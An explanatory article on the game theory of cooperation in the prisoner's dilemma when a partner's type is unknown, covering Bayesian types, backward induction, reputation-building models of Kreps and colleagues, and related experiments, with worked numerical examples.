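# Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when the partner's type is unknown

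## The prisoner's dilemma and uncertainty about a partner's type

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950, during the Rand Corporation's work on game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry credits the name to Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain their idea to an audience of psychologists. In his story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Staying silent is cooperating, and confessing is defecting.

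In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player knows what the other wants, but people rarely know this about strangers. A player may suspect that the partner would cooperate with anybody, or with anybody who also cooperates. In 1982, four economists showed that a small suspicion of this kind can sustain cooperation in a long game. Game theorists have since argued over when and why doubt about a partner makes selfish people cooperate.

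### Payoffs and dominance

The units of payoff are arbitrary, so we can set the payoff to 0 for mutual defection and 1 for mutual cooperation. The game then has two parameters. The temptation, b > 1, is the payoff from defecting on a partner who cooperates. The exploitation loss, ℓ > 0, is what a player loses by cooperating with a partner who defects.

| The player's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
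|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −ℓ |
| Player defects | b | 0 |

A further condition, b − ℓ < 2, ensures that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other.

Take b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1. If the partner cooperates, defecting yields 1.5 and cooperating yields 1. If the partner defects, defecting yields 0 and cooperating yields −1. Defecting yields 0.5 more in the first case and 1 more in the second. Game theorists call it the dominant choice because it is better whatever the partner does, so the player doesn't need to guess what the partner will do.

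Defecting is better whatever the player believes about the partner. Suppose the player thinks the partner will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating is then worth p − (1 − p)ℓ on average and defecting is worth pb, so defecting is better by p(b − 1) + (1 − p)ℓ. With the numbers above, this difference is 1 − p/2, which shrinks as p rises but never falls below 0.5. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs to reach this conclusion.

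### Why defection spreads through a game of known length

In a ten-round version of the game, the same two people see each other's past moves, and each player's total payoff is the sum over all rounds. Repetition seems to help cooperation, because a player can punish a defection in one round by defecting in the next.

In round ten, both players defect, as they would in a single game, because no rounds follow. Cooperating in round nine can't change what the partner does in round ten, so both players defect in round nine too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to round eight and every earlier round. Each player ends with 0, whereas cooperating in all ten rounds would have given each of them 10. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, found the result disturbing because people in experiments commonly cooperate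 for at least part of such a game.

Backward induction needs much stronger assumptions than dominance does. To defect in round nine, a player must be sure that the partner will defect in round ten whatever happens now. To defect in round eight, she must also be sure that he is sure of the same thing about her. Each extra round adds another such requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports an objection from Wlodek Rabinowicz and others that the argument requires each player to keep expecting a rational defection next round, even after a long run of cooperation that the theory rules out. A slight doubt about the partner, or about whether the partner has doubts, is enough to make the argument fail.

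An open-ended game has no last round from which to reason backward. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, and that the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after. Cooperating throughout yields 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − δ), while defecting at once yields b and then 0 afterward. Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is at least (b − 1)/b, which is one third when b = 1.5. Two selfish players who know everything about each other can therefore keep cooperating. They can also settle into permanent defection, and results known as folk theorems show that almost any amount of cooperation in between is possible too. Uncertainty about the partner is more useful for explaining cooperation in a single encounter, or in a game whose last round both players know in advance.

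### Types, priors and updating

John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) showed how to analyse a game whose players do not know each other's payoffs. In such a game, a player's choice depends on what she expects the other's payoffs to be, on what she thinks he expects hers to be, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by adding an imaginary lottery at the start of the game that gives each player a type. Each player learns only his or her own type, but both know the odds. One can also imagine that chance draws the players from a large population whose make-up everyone knows. An opponent's unknown motives then pose the same kind of problem as an unseen hand of cards.

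A player's type consists of the private characteristics that govern their choices, such as a set of payoffs or a fixed rule of conduct. These two kinds of type are closely related, because Harsanyi showed that a player who cannot use some strategy can be modeled as one who would suffer a ruinous loss by using it. Kreps and colleagues accordingly describe their cooperative type both as someone with only one strategy available and as someone whose payoffs make that strategy the best. A type need not concern kindness. In *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014), the players are unsure of each other's patience, which matters because the threat of future punishment does little to deter someone who cares little about the future.

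Here, a strategic player is one who maximises the payoffs in the table and has no fixed rule. The prior, π, is the probability before play that the partner is of the cooperative type being discussed. Most of the literature assumes, for convenience, that both players hold the same prior and know that they do. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, drops this assumption because two strangers have no obvious reason to agree about how generous strangers are.

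Once play begins, players learn from what they see. Suppose that π is 0.2, that the cooperative type always cooperates in the first round, and that strategic players do so 40% of the time. The partner cooperates. Of 100 such partners, 20 are cooperative and all 20 cooperate, while 80 are strategic and 32 of those cooperate. That makes 52 cooperating partners, of whom 20 are the real thing, so the probability that this one is cooperative has risen from 0.2 to 20/52, or about 0.38. In general, if a share s of strategic players cooperates, Bayes' rule gives

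new probability = π / (π + (1 − π)s).

A player's reputation is the probability that others currently assign to that player being the cooperative type. If strategic players keep cooperating 40% of the time, a second cooperative move raises this probability to 0.61 and a third raises it to 0.80. A defection in the first round would have reduced it to zero, because the cooperative type always cooperates in that round.

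How much a cooperative move reveals about the partner's type depends on s. If every strategic player cooperates, s is 1 and the probability stays at 0.2 because the two types behave alike, which is called pooling. If no strategic player cooperates, s is 0 and a single cooperative move shows that the partner is not strategic, which is called separation. If s is 0.4, a cooperative move is partial evidence, and the strategic player is mixing, that is, choosing at random with fixed odds.

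Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, show why a selfish player might leave such a choice to chance, using a different game in which a monopolist faces a series of firms that might enter its market. Some monopolists profit from fighting an entrant and always fight. Ordinary ones lose by fighting, though they may gain overall if it scares off later firms. Towards the end of the series, if ordinary monopolists always fought, a fight would reveal nothing about the monopolist's type, and the next firm would enter anyway. If they never fought, a single fight would convince every firm that the monopolist was the type that always fights, so bluffing would be very profitable. In equilibrium, ordinary monopolists therefore fight at random, just often enough that a firm that has seen a fight is indifferent between entering and staying out.

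### Equilibrium when types are private

A Bayesian equilibrium assigns a strategy to every type of each player, such that each type does best given its beliefs about the partner's type and the strategies in use. It must include strategies even for types that neither player actually is. A strategic player facing another strategic player must still consider what a cooperative partner would do, because she cannot tell which type she faces.

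This definition is too lenient for a game with several rounds. It requires each strategy to be optimal only along the course that play actually takes, so an equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would never carry out. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed requiring every decision to be part of an optimal plan for the rest of the game, including decisions at points that play never reaches. In a sequential equilibrium, each player has definite beliefs at every decision point about what has happened so far, those beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies, and the player's strategy from there on is optimal given those beliefs. Many later papers use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a slightly weaker concept that leaves out a technical restriction on beliefs.

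If both types are supposed to cooperate in round one and a player defects, applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero, so the theorist must stipulate what the other player now believes about the defector's type. That choice can determine the outcome. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrates this with a university that cannot tell which applicants love economics (10% of the population) and which hate it (90%). If the university admits a lover, it and the student each gain 20. If it admits a hater, each loses 10. A rejected applicant loses 1 for the effort of applying. In one equilibrium, only the lovers apply and the university admits them. In another, nobody applies, because the university would believe any applicant to be a hater with probability 0.9 and would reject the application. Since nobody applies, nothing in the game contradicts that belief.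 Rasmusen gives an argument for the belief and one against it. If an unexpected application is just a mistake, and both types are equally prone to mistakes, the university has no reason to change its initial estimate of 90%. But a hater could not gain by applying whatever the university believed, so a rule proposed by Cho and Kreps in 1987 requires the university to take any applicant to be a lover, which rules out the second equilibrium. Economists have devised several other rules for such beliefs but have not agreed on one.

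### Kinds of cooperative partner

Writers on this subject have put quite different people into the role of the possible cooperator.

The simplest type is the honest player, who cooperates whatever the partner does or has done. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (Lukyanov and Li, 2025) builds its model around this type. The later *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) uses "honest" for agents who cooperate with partners whose record is clean and defect on partners who carry a mark for past exploitation. Those agents are not honest players in the sense used here, because their cooperation depends on the partner's record.

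A conditional cooperator cooperates as long as the partner does and answers defection with defection. The best-known version is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A harsher version, often called grim, cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for good. A player who has defected can therefore restore cooperation with tit-for-tat but not with grim. Suppose, in a three-round game with b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, that a player defects, then cooperates, then defects again. Tit-for-tat defects in round two but cooperates again in round three, so she gets 1.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 2. Grim defects in both rounds, so she gets 0.5. Against either strategy, she would get 3.5 by cooperating twice and defecting only in the last round. With a partner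 like this, a player's choice today affects what happens tomorrow, which backward induction ruled out.

Some players follow no rule but have different payoffs. Kreps and colleagues consider a player who "enjoys" cooperation when the partner cooperates, so that for this player b is below 1. Cooperation is then the best response to cooperation, and defection is still the best response to defection. Hashidate's model produces similar behaviour from a more familiar motive. Each player cares about his or her own payoff plus a private weight, α, times the partner's. With b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 1 + α and defecting on one is worth 1.5 − α, so cooperating is better if α is above 0.25. Cooperating with a defector is worth −1 + 1.5α, against 0 for defecting, so it is better only if α is above about 0.67. A player with a weight below 0.25 therefore always defects, one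 above 0.67 always cooperates, and one in between cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors. If ℓ were smaller than b − 1, the order of the two cutoffs would reverse, and players between them would cooperate only with defectors.

A preference for answering like with like differs from tit-for-tat, though the two are easy to confuse. Tit-for-tat responds to what the partner did last time, so it needs a repeated game. The preference depends on what the player expects the partner to do now, so it can operate in a single encounter. For instance, a player with α = 0.5 cooperates if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that her partner will cooperate. Two such players may still both defect if each thinks the chance is lower than that.

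A strategic player has no such preference. Her payoffs are the ones in the table whatever her partner's type, and in any single round she earns more by defecting. The possibility of a cooperative partner could still change what she does through the partner's conduct in later rounds, her own reluctance to exploit a decent person, or signs that let cooperators find each other. Or the effect might depend mostly on which cooperative types the theorist chose to include in the model.

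## Why partners who always cooperate do not make selfish players cooperate

Strategic players do not cooperate just because they think their partners are probably decent. Suppose that every partner is either an honest player, who cooperates whatever happens, or another strategic player. A strategic player then defects no matter how common she thinks honest players are, both in a single round and in a game of known length.

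### One round

Let q be the probability that the partner cooperates. Honest partners always cooperate, so if a share s of strategic partners also cooperates, then q = π + (1 − π)s. As in any single round, a strategic player gains q(b − 1) + (1 − q)ℓ by defecting, which is positive for every q. All strategic players therefore defect, so s = 0 and q = π.

In a single round, the partner's type matters only through q, as Hashidate shows for altruistic players. A higher q can persuade a moderately altruistic player to cooperate, but a strategic player gains by defecting at any q, and q changes only the size of that gain. Honest partners can even increase it. With b = 2.5 and ℓ = 1, the gain rises from 1 when no partner is honest to 1.5 when all of them are.

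Letting the players talk first doesn't help. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) includes a short proof that a player for whom defection is dominant will defect after any exchange of messages, whatever she believes. A promise might convince her that her partner is honest, but she would still earn more by defecting.

### Ten rounds

When the only other type is the honest player, who always cooperates, a selfish player in a repeated game cannot gain later by cooperating now. This follows from backward induction.

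The one-round result applies in round ten, whatever happened in rounds one to nine and whatever value of q that play suggests. Strategic players defect and honest players cooperate.

In round nine, a strategic player therefore knows how each type will act in round ten, and her move can't change that. If she enters round ten believing that her partner is honest with probability r, her expected payoff in that round is rb. Her move in round nine doesn't affect r, because she learns about him only from his move, which he makes without seeing hers. Her two options thus differ only in her round-nine payoff, which is higher if she defects.

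The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Suppose strategic players defect in all of the last n rounds, whatever has happened before. Those rounds are then worth nrb to a strategic player whichever move she makes in the round before them, so she defects in that round too.

The argument holds whatever the size of π, even if the two players disagree about it. But each player must be sure that no third type exists, and sure that the other player is sure of this too. Defecting in round one reveals that a player is strategic, but this does not hurt her, because an honest partner will cooperate regardless and a strategic partner would have defected anyway.

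Suppose 90% of partners are honest, b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1. The table gives a player's total payoff over ten rounds under four plans, assuming strategic partners always defect.

| Plan | Against an honest partner | Against a strategic partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in every round | 15 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Cooperate in round one, then defect | 14.5 | −1 | 12.95 |
| Cooperate until the partner defects | 10 | −1 | 8.9 |
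| Cooperate in every round | 10 | −10 | 8 |

Cooperating in round one lowers a strategic player's payoff by 0.55 on average and gains her nothing later. After that round she knows her partner's type, because only honest partners have cooperated. Nine times in ten her partner is honest and will cooperate to the end, so she earns 1.5 a round by exploiting him instead of the 1 a round they could each have earned by cooperating. Honest players follow the last plan in the table and average 8, so they do worse than the strategic players even though they make up nine tenths of the population.

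Cooperation can also fail when the suspected type is less forgiving. Kreps and colleagues consider a game in which one player may enjoy mutual cooperation and both know that the other is strategic. The strategic player defects in the last round. The other player expects this and defects too, since he enjoys cooperation only when his partner returns it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that outcome, so both defect in that round as well, and the same reasoning again applies to every earlier round.

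### What a reputation for honesty is worth

Suppose a strategic player has persuaded her partner that she is honest. If he is strategic, he now expects to earn b in every round by defecting on her, so he defects. If he is honest, he would have cooperated anyway. She gave up gains from defection to build her reputation, and its only effect is that others can safely exploit her.

*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) applies this point to theories of altruism. In its model, some players get a "warm glow" from cooperating, an extra payoff that doesn't depend on what the partner does. The experiment used a game with b of about 1.44 and ℓ of about 0.78. A player whose warm glow is worth more than 0.78 cooperates whatever she expects her partner to do, which makes her an honest player. A player whose warm glow is between 0.44 and 0.78 cooperates only if she thinks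 her partner is likely enough to cooperate too.

Strategic players may have reason to imitate the weaker kind of altruist, who stops cooperating once they expect defection. The stronger kind cooperates whatever they expect, so appearing cooperative does not change what they do. Cooper and colleagues conclude that if cooperation is dominant for the altruists, "there is no basis for reputation building". Strategic players have a reason to build a reputation only if the altruists are willing to defect against defectors.

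When too many partners always cooperate, even players who like to cooperate can have less reason to do so. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) study a two-round game in which conditional cooperators may cooperate in the first round partly to encourage their partner to cooperate in the second. "Committed cooperators", who prefer to cooperate whatever their partner does, need no encouragement. Andreoni and Samuelson therefore limit the share of committed cooperators to the square of the share of all players who would cooperate in a single round. If half would cooperate in a single round, at most a quarter may be committed cooperators.

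Few people in experiments behave like honest players. Cooper and colleagues had 40 students play 20 one-round games, each against a new partner, and only one student cooperated in all of the last ten. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for duty players, who value cooperating for its own sake. In some of the five-round games, all payoffs shrank by three quarters after each round. Anyone whose sense of duty outweighed the money in round one should have cooperated unconditionally in the last two rounds, when the stakes were at most 1/64 as large. Most subjects who had cooperated early instead responded to what their partner had just done, and Chakraborty estimates that only 1–4% of subjects were duty players. The proof doesn't depend on these figures, because it holds for any prior. But given the figures, honest players probably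 don't account for much of the cooperation in such experiments.

### When one player moves first

Now suppose that one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. An honest second mover cooperates either way, so the first mover gets b by defecting and 1 by cooperating. A strategic second mover defects either way, so the first mover gets 0 by defecting and −ℓ by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so a strategic first mover defects however likely the second mover is to be honest.

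This changes if some second movers return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. Let r now be the probability of meeting one of them, and suppose that all other second movers always defect. Cooperating is then worth r − (1 − r)ℓ, and defecting is worth 0. A strategic first mover does at least as well by cooperating if

r ≥ ℓ/(1 + ℓ),

which is one half when ℓ = 1. Holdahl and Wu (2023), in *Institutional Screening and the Sustainability of Conditional Cooperation*, derive this threshold for a population of conditional cooperators and selfish players. The temptation b doesn't appear in it, because no second mover in that population cooperates with a defector.

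Adding honest second movers makes the first mover's choice depend on b again, and can prevent cooperation that would otherwise occur. Suppose that 60 of 100 second movers return cooperation and 40 always defect, with b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1. If all 60 punish defection, cooperating is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to the first mover and defecting is worth 0, so she cooperates. Now let 20 of the 60 become honest. Cooperating is still worth 0.2, but defecting is worth 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, so she defects. Her cooperation is as likely to be returned as before, but some partners will now cooperate even if she defects.

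Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, asked 106 online workers and 143 students how they would respond to each possible first move in eight games with different payoffs. In one game, b was 2 and ℓ about 0.37, which gives a threshold of about 27%, and 33% of the workers chose to cooperate only with a cooperator. A strategic first mover should therefore have cooperated if all the other workers always defected. But across the eight games, 12% of the workers' responses were to cooperate either way, and another 5% were to cooperate only after a defection. If those averages held in this game, enough workers would have cooperated with a defector to make defecting the better choice, worth about 0.34 to the first mover compared with about 0.25 for cooperating.

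In the four games where mutual defection paid almost as much as mutual cooperation, the threshold was 69% or 78% and the share of conditional cooperators stayed below half, so a strategic first mover should have defected there too. These shares describe choices rather than fixed types, since more than 70% of participants changed their response at least once as the payoffs changed.

### Partners who meet only once

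Suppose a selfish player meets a new partner in every round, and each partner sees everything she has done, chooses at the same time as she does, and never meets her again. A strategic partner defects whatever her record, because the one-round result applies, and an honest partner cooperates whatever her record. Since her record doesn't change what her partners do, she has no reason to give up any payoff for a good one. In Li and Lukyanov's model, a mark for past exploitation does matter, but only because the agents they call honest refuse to cooperate with someone who carries it.

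*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) considers a wider range of types in a setting where new partners see a few of each other's past actions. Some agents are committed to fixed rules, which may include rewarding a good record. If these agents are rare enough, defection by everyone else remains an equilibrium, whatever the rules are. A player who starts to cooperate does worse against almost every partner, and only the few committed agents might reward her for it. This result is weaker than the one for honest players because it doesn't rule out other equilibria in which people cooperate.

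The order of moves also matters, because the second mover's record can influence a new partner who moves first. Cooperating is worth his while if her record convinces him that she returns cooperation with probability at least ℓ/(1 + ℓ) and otherwise defects. If her record showed that she cooperates with everyone, including those who defected on her, he would defect.

Even among strangers, a defection might set off a chain of defections that eventually reaches the person who began it. Cooper and colleagues prevented this in their one-round games by arranging the pairings so that no player's choice could affect anyone he or she would meet later. Strategic players who understood the game would not have cooperated at all, but the students cooperated 38% of the time in the first ten games and 22% of the time in the last ten.

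### Three changes that can reverse the result

The proof for repeated games assumes that the cooperative type never reacts to defection. If partners retaliate, as tit-for-tat players do, a player who defects now can lose more in later rounds than she gains immediately. Rasmusen notes that a player who is nearly sure she faces tit-for-tat does best to cooperate until close to the end, whereas one who is nearly sure she faces an honest player has no reason to cooperate even once.

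Retaliation requires a later round, but a change in the payoffs can lead to cooperation even in a single round. Lukyanov and Li suppose that a strategic player suffers a moral cost, m, when she defects on an honest partner. If m is greater than b − 1, she prefers to cooperate with a partner she knows is honest, and a high enough prior probability that the partner is honest can have the same effect.

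The third change is to let players recognise or choose their partners. In the proof, a strategic player meets honest partners as often as anyone else, however she behaves. Holdahl and Wu instead let an institution charge for entry to a separate zone, at a price that conditional cooperators will pay and selfish players will not.

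## The view that selfish players cooperate to build a reputation

A partner who punishes defection gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate, as long as more rounds follow. Kreps and colleagues add that a selfish player will behave like such a partner if he benefits from being mistaken for one. The other player may then gain by cooperating too, even if he suspects the first is pretending. Two entirely selfish players can therefore cooperate for most of a long game. The theory requires only that one player believe there is a small chance the other is not selfish.

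### A partner who may be bound to tit-for-tat

In the first of two models by Kreps and colleagues, two players, Row and Column, play a game of known length. Column is strategic, and both players know it. With probability π, Row can play only tit-for-tat; otherwise she is strategic. Only she knows which. Equilibrium play near the end of the game is so complicated that Kreps and colleagues do not describe it in full, but instead prove limits that hold in every sequential equilibrium.

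The proof starts from what happens once Row makes a move that tit-for-tat would never make. Both players then know that she is strategic, each knows that the other knows, and so on. The rest of the game is an ordinary one of known length between two selfish players, so both defect to the end and earn 0.

A strategic Row never cooperates just after Column has defected, because that would reveal her type. She would do worse in the current round than by defecting, and would earn 0 afterward. If she defects instead, she can guarantee herself at least 0 later by continuing to defect. So if Column defects, he can be sure that Row will defect in the next round, whichever type she is.

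Now suppose that n rounds remain, that Column cooperated in the round before, and that he thinks Row is bound to tit-for-tat with probability q. He could cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. Against tit-for-tat this earns him n. Against a strategic Row, the worst result is −ℓ, from the one round in which she defects on him. His expected payoff in equilibrium must therefore be at least

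qn − ℓ.

If he defected in the previous round, he can still regain Row's cooperation, but he must first cooperate in one round when she is certain to defect. He loses ℓ in that round and then has one fewer round left, so his expected payoff is at least q(n − 1) − 2ℓ.

These limits also give one for Row, because a strategic Row can copy tit-for-tat to the end. Column does no worse if she does so than he does in equilibrium, so his limits still hold. Her payoff can't fall far below his either. When she copies his moves one round late, each round in which he exploits her must come before a round in which she exploits him, or else he never cooperates again. He can be ahead by at most one such round, which is worth b + ℓ. Row's expected payoff is therefore at least

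q(n − 1) − 3ℓ − b.

Suppose now that Column has just cooperated, so that tit-for-tat would cooperate too. If a strategic Row defects, she earns at most b in this round and nothing afterward. If she cooperates, she loses at most ℓ in this round, and her expected payoff from the remaining n − 1 rounds is at least q(n − 2) − 3ℓ − b. Cooperating is therefore certainly better when

n > (2b + 4ℓ + 2q)/q.

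With b = 1.5, ℓ = 1 and q = 0.1, this means more than 72 rounds must remain. With 100 rounds left, defecting earns Row at most 1.5, while cooperating earns her at least −1 + 9.8 − 4.5 = 4.3 on average.

A strategic Row thus does what tit-for-tat would do until fairly near the end. Because both types behave alike, Column learns nothing about her type during this time, and q stays at π. He may think it 90% likely that Row is selfish and will eventually defect, but he knows that she won't do it yet.

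### How long the cooperation lasts

Column could still defect early on. He would gain b − 1 in that round, but Row would respond by defecting, and he would have to cooperate once while she defects to restore cooperation. If he does so immediately, he earns b − ℓ over the two rounds, less than the 2 he would earn by cooperating in both. If he waits longer, he earns 0 in each extra round. Since he can secure almost 1 a round in the early part of the game by cooperating, he cannot defect very often in any equilibrium.

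With b = 1.5, ℓ = 1 and π = 0.1, the proof shows that Column defects fewer than 82 times before the last 72 rounds. Row answers each defection with one of her own, so at most 236 rounds include a defection, however long the game is. In every sequential equilibrium of a 1,000-round game, both players therefore cooperate in more than three quarters of the rounds. This conclusion is much stronger than what the folk theorems give for open-ended games, because those theorems also allow permanent defection.

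Early defections by Column also hurt both players. If an equilibrium includes one, the players could leave it out and carry on as if it had never happened, and this would be another equilibrium that is better for both. Kreps and colleagues therefore consider equilibria that are not Pareto-dominated, meaning that no other equilibrium makes one player better off without making the other worse off. In these, nobody defects while more than

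1 + (2b + 4ℓ + 2π)/π

rounds remain. With the same numbers, this comes to 73. The limit depends on the payoffs and on π but not on the length of the game, so a longer game adds rounds of cooperation at the beginning and leaves the uncertain stretch at the end no longer than before.

Kreps and colleagues point out that the limit is loose. If b = 1.5, ℓ = 1 and Column is practically certain that Row is bound to tit-for-tat, the formula gives 10 rounds, although Column should defect only in the last. At π = 0.1 the limit is 73 rounds, which covers the whole of a ten-round experiment, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether selfish players would cooperate in one. At π = 0.01 the limit is 703 rounds. For games shorter than the limit, we have to calculate directly whether selfish players would cooperate.

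### When both players know the truth

Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation can survive even if Column knows that Row is selfish. Column therefore need not take a stranger for someone who can only play tit-for-tat, which may seem far-fetched. Backward induction requires Row's selfishness to be common knowledge, which means that both know she is selfish, both know that they both know, and so on without end.

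Suppose a friend of Row's has told Column that Row is selfish, but Row does not know whether the friend has told him. For all she knows, Column still thinks she could be bound to tit-for-tat, so she has a reason to keep cooperating as if she were. Defecting would end a run of cooperation that benefits Column too, so he keeps cooperating as if he did not know she was selfish.

Now suppose Row finds out that the friend has talked, but Column isn't sure she knows. Row knows that she cannot fool Column, but he thinks she may still hope to, so he keeps acting as though he were fooled. Row can count on this, so she keeps playing tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues describe these two cases in the abstract and note that one can keep adding layers of uncertainty about what the other player knows. At every layer, the players cooperate until near the end of the game, as long as Row's selfishness is not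 common knowledge.

These cases show that the reputation explanation can apply even when people in experiments know that their partners want money, because each may still be unsure what the other makes of that knowledge. Similarly, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds allows cooperation.

### Whether tit-for-tat players must be irrational

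Another complaint is that no player who simply adds up the payoffs from each round would be committed to tit-for-tat. Payoffs can make tit-for-tat the best plan only if they reward whole sequences of moves. Changing the payoffs within a round can commit a player to always cooperating or always defecting, but neither type changes what strategic players do. Some economists have therefore called players with more elaborate commitments "crazy" types.

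Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, show that the theory does not need a player who is bound to tit-for-tat. They replace him with a player who is free to make any move and maximises the sum of his payoffs, but does not know exactly what those payoffs are. This player believes that his choices will affect his payoffs only if he has met one of certain very rare partners. He thinks such a meeting unlikely, but he plans for it because his choices make no difference otherwise. Weinstein and Yildiz choose his beliefs about these partners so that tit-for-tat is the only plan he can justify. An ordinary strategic player who meets him faces the same problem as with a player bound to tit-for-tat, and so behaves in the same way.

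This answers the charge of irrationality, but the beliefs it requires are intricate, especially in long games, and a reader may find a stubborn rule-follower more plausible. Weinstein and Yildiz also leave open how far their result would hold if all players knew their own payoffs. The possible payoffs must also differ substantially from those of the dilemma. If it is common knowledge that everyone's payoffs are close to those in the table, all players defect in every round, however long the game. With a tit-for-tat type, by contrast, even a tiny prior probability of that type is enough for cooperation if the game is long enough.

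### Partners who may enjoy cooperating

Kreps and colleagues' second model changes only the payoffs within a round. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, so b is below 1 for that player. In one sequential equilibrium, both players cooperate until the last few rounds. If either defects earlier, the other concludes that the defector has ordinary payoffs and both defect from then on, so selfish players cooperate to avoid revealing that they are selfish.

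Cooperation in this model requires each player to be unsure of the other's type. If it is common knowledge that one player is strategic, both defect in every round, as the previous section showed. Kreps and colleagues consider it a more important limitation that defecting in every round also remains an equilibrium. Even two people who are certain that they both enjoy mutual cooperation will defect if each expects the other to. The model doesn't guarantee that players will settle on the equilibrium that is better for both, though one can argue that sensible players would. A player bound to tit-for-tat avoids this problem because she cooperates in the first round whatever anybody expects.

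*Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (2016) studies a similar but more varied population. Each player has a private premium, an extra payoff from mutual cooperation, which is negative for players who dislike mutual cooperation. One example in the paper, converted to the payoffs used here, has b = 1.5, ℓ = 0.5 and premiums spread evenly between −2 and 2. The 37.5% of players with a premium above 0.5 would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one.

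In a single round, none of them cooperates. Too many partners would defect, and if only the players keenest to cooperate did so, there would be too few of them to make it worthwhile. With two rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the 48% of players with a premium above about 0.09 cooperate in round one. About a tenth of all players have premiums between 0.09 and 0.5. Defection is dominant for them in a single round, and they cooperate in round one only because of what they gain from it in round two. After mutual cooperation in round one, they defect, as do players with premiums between 0.5 and about 0.78, who would like to continue cooperating but are too unsure of their partners. The remaining 64% of those who cooperated in round one are willing to cooperate again. Here too, defection in both rounds is always an equilibrium.

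### Two, three and four rounds

A simpler symmetric game can be solved exactly when it has few rounds. Each player is a grim conditional cooperator with probability π and strategic otherwise. Any defection ends cooperation for good, and both players earn 0 in later rounds.

In a two-round game, a strategic player defects in round two in any case. Suppose that all other strategic players cooperate in round one. If she defects in that round, she earns b and then 0. If she cooperates, she earns 1 and then has a probability π of meeting a conditional cooperator whom she can exploit for b. Cooperating is at least as good if 1 + πb ≥ b, or

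π ≥ (b − 1)/b.

With b = 1.5, this is one third. The formula is the same as for the continuation probability in an open-ended game, because in both cases the player gives up b − 1 today for a chance of earning b tomorrow.

With three rounds, the prior can be lower. A strategic player still won't cooperate in the second-to-last round unless she then thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that her partner is a conditional cooperator. But her partner's cooperation in round one can raise her belief to that level, because if some strategic players defect in that round, conditional cooperators make up a larger share of those who cooperate.

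In an example with ℓ = 1, 10 of 60 possible partners are conditional cooperators, so π is 1/6. Of the 50 strategic partners, 20 cooperate in round one and 30 defect. Conditional cooperators therefore make up 10 of the 30 partners who cooperate, and the probability that a cooperating partner is one of them rises to one third. Everyone who cooperated in round one cooperates again in round two, and the strategic players defect in round three.

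Strategic players split between cooperating and defecting in round one, so both choices must have the same expected payoff. Half of all partners cooperate, so defecting earns 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Cooperating earns 1 half the time and −1 half the time, which averages zero, but it also gives a one-half chance of going on to the last two rounds, which are worth 1.5. Cooperating therefore also earns 0.75. No strategic player cooperates in a three-round game with these payoffs if the prior is below 1/6.

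Cooper and colleagues give equations for a game of any length. In the notation used here, let r be the current probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator and q the probability that the partner will cooperate in this round. Write r′ and q′ for the same quantities in the next round if both players cooperate now. Bayes' rule gives

r′ = r/q.

If strategic players are also willing to defect in the next round, the rest of the game is worth bq′ to them. They are therefore indifferent now if

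q(b − 1) + (1 − q)ℓ = q × bq′.

The left side is what a player gains by defecting in this round, and the right side is what the player loses later as a result. In the last round, strategic players defect and q equals r. One can then work back from there to find the prior that such a path must start with.

With four rounds, b = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, the resulting prior is 2/15, or about 0.13. The table tracks 150 possible partners, 20 of them conditional cooperators. It assumes the player has cooperated so far, and it leaves out strategic partners once they defect.

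| Round | Probability of a conditional cooperator | Strategic partners remaining | Number who cooperate in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20/150 = 0.13 | 130 | 100 |
| 2 | 20/120 = 0.17 | 100 | 40 |
| 3 | 20/60 = 0.33 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 20/60 = 0.33 | 40 | 0 |

In round one, 120 of the 150 partners cooperate, so defecting earns 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Cooperating earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 immediately, plus a 0.8 chance of reaching later rounds worth 0.75, for a total of 1.2. In round two, half of the remaining 120 partners cooperate, and both moves earn 0.75. In round three, defecting earns 1.5. Cooperating earns 1 plus a one-third chance of 1.5 in the last round, which also totals 1.5.

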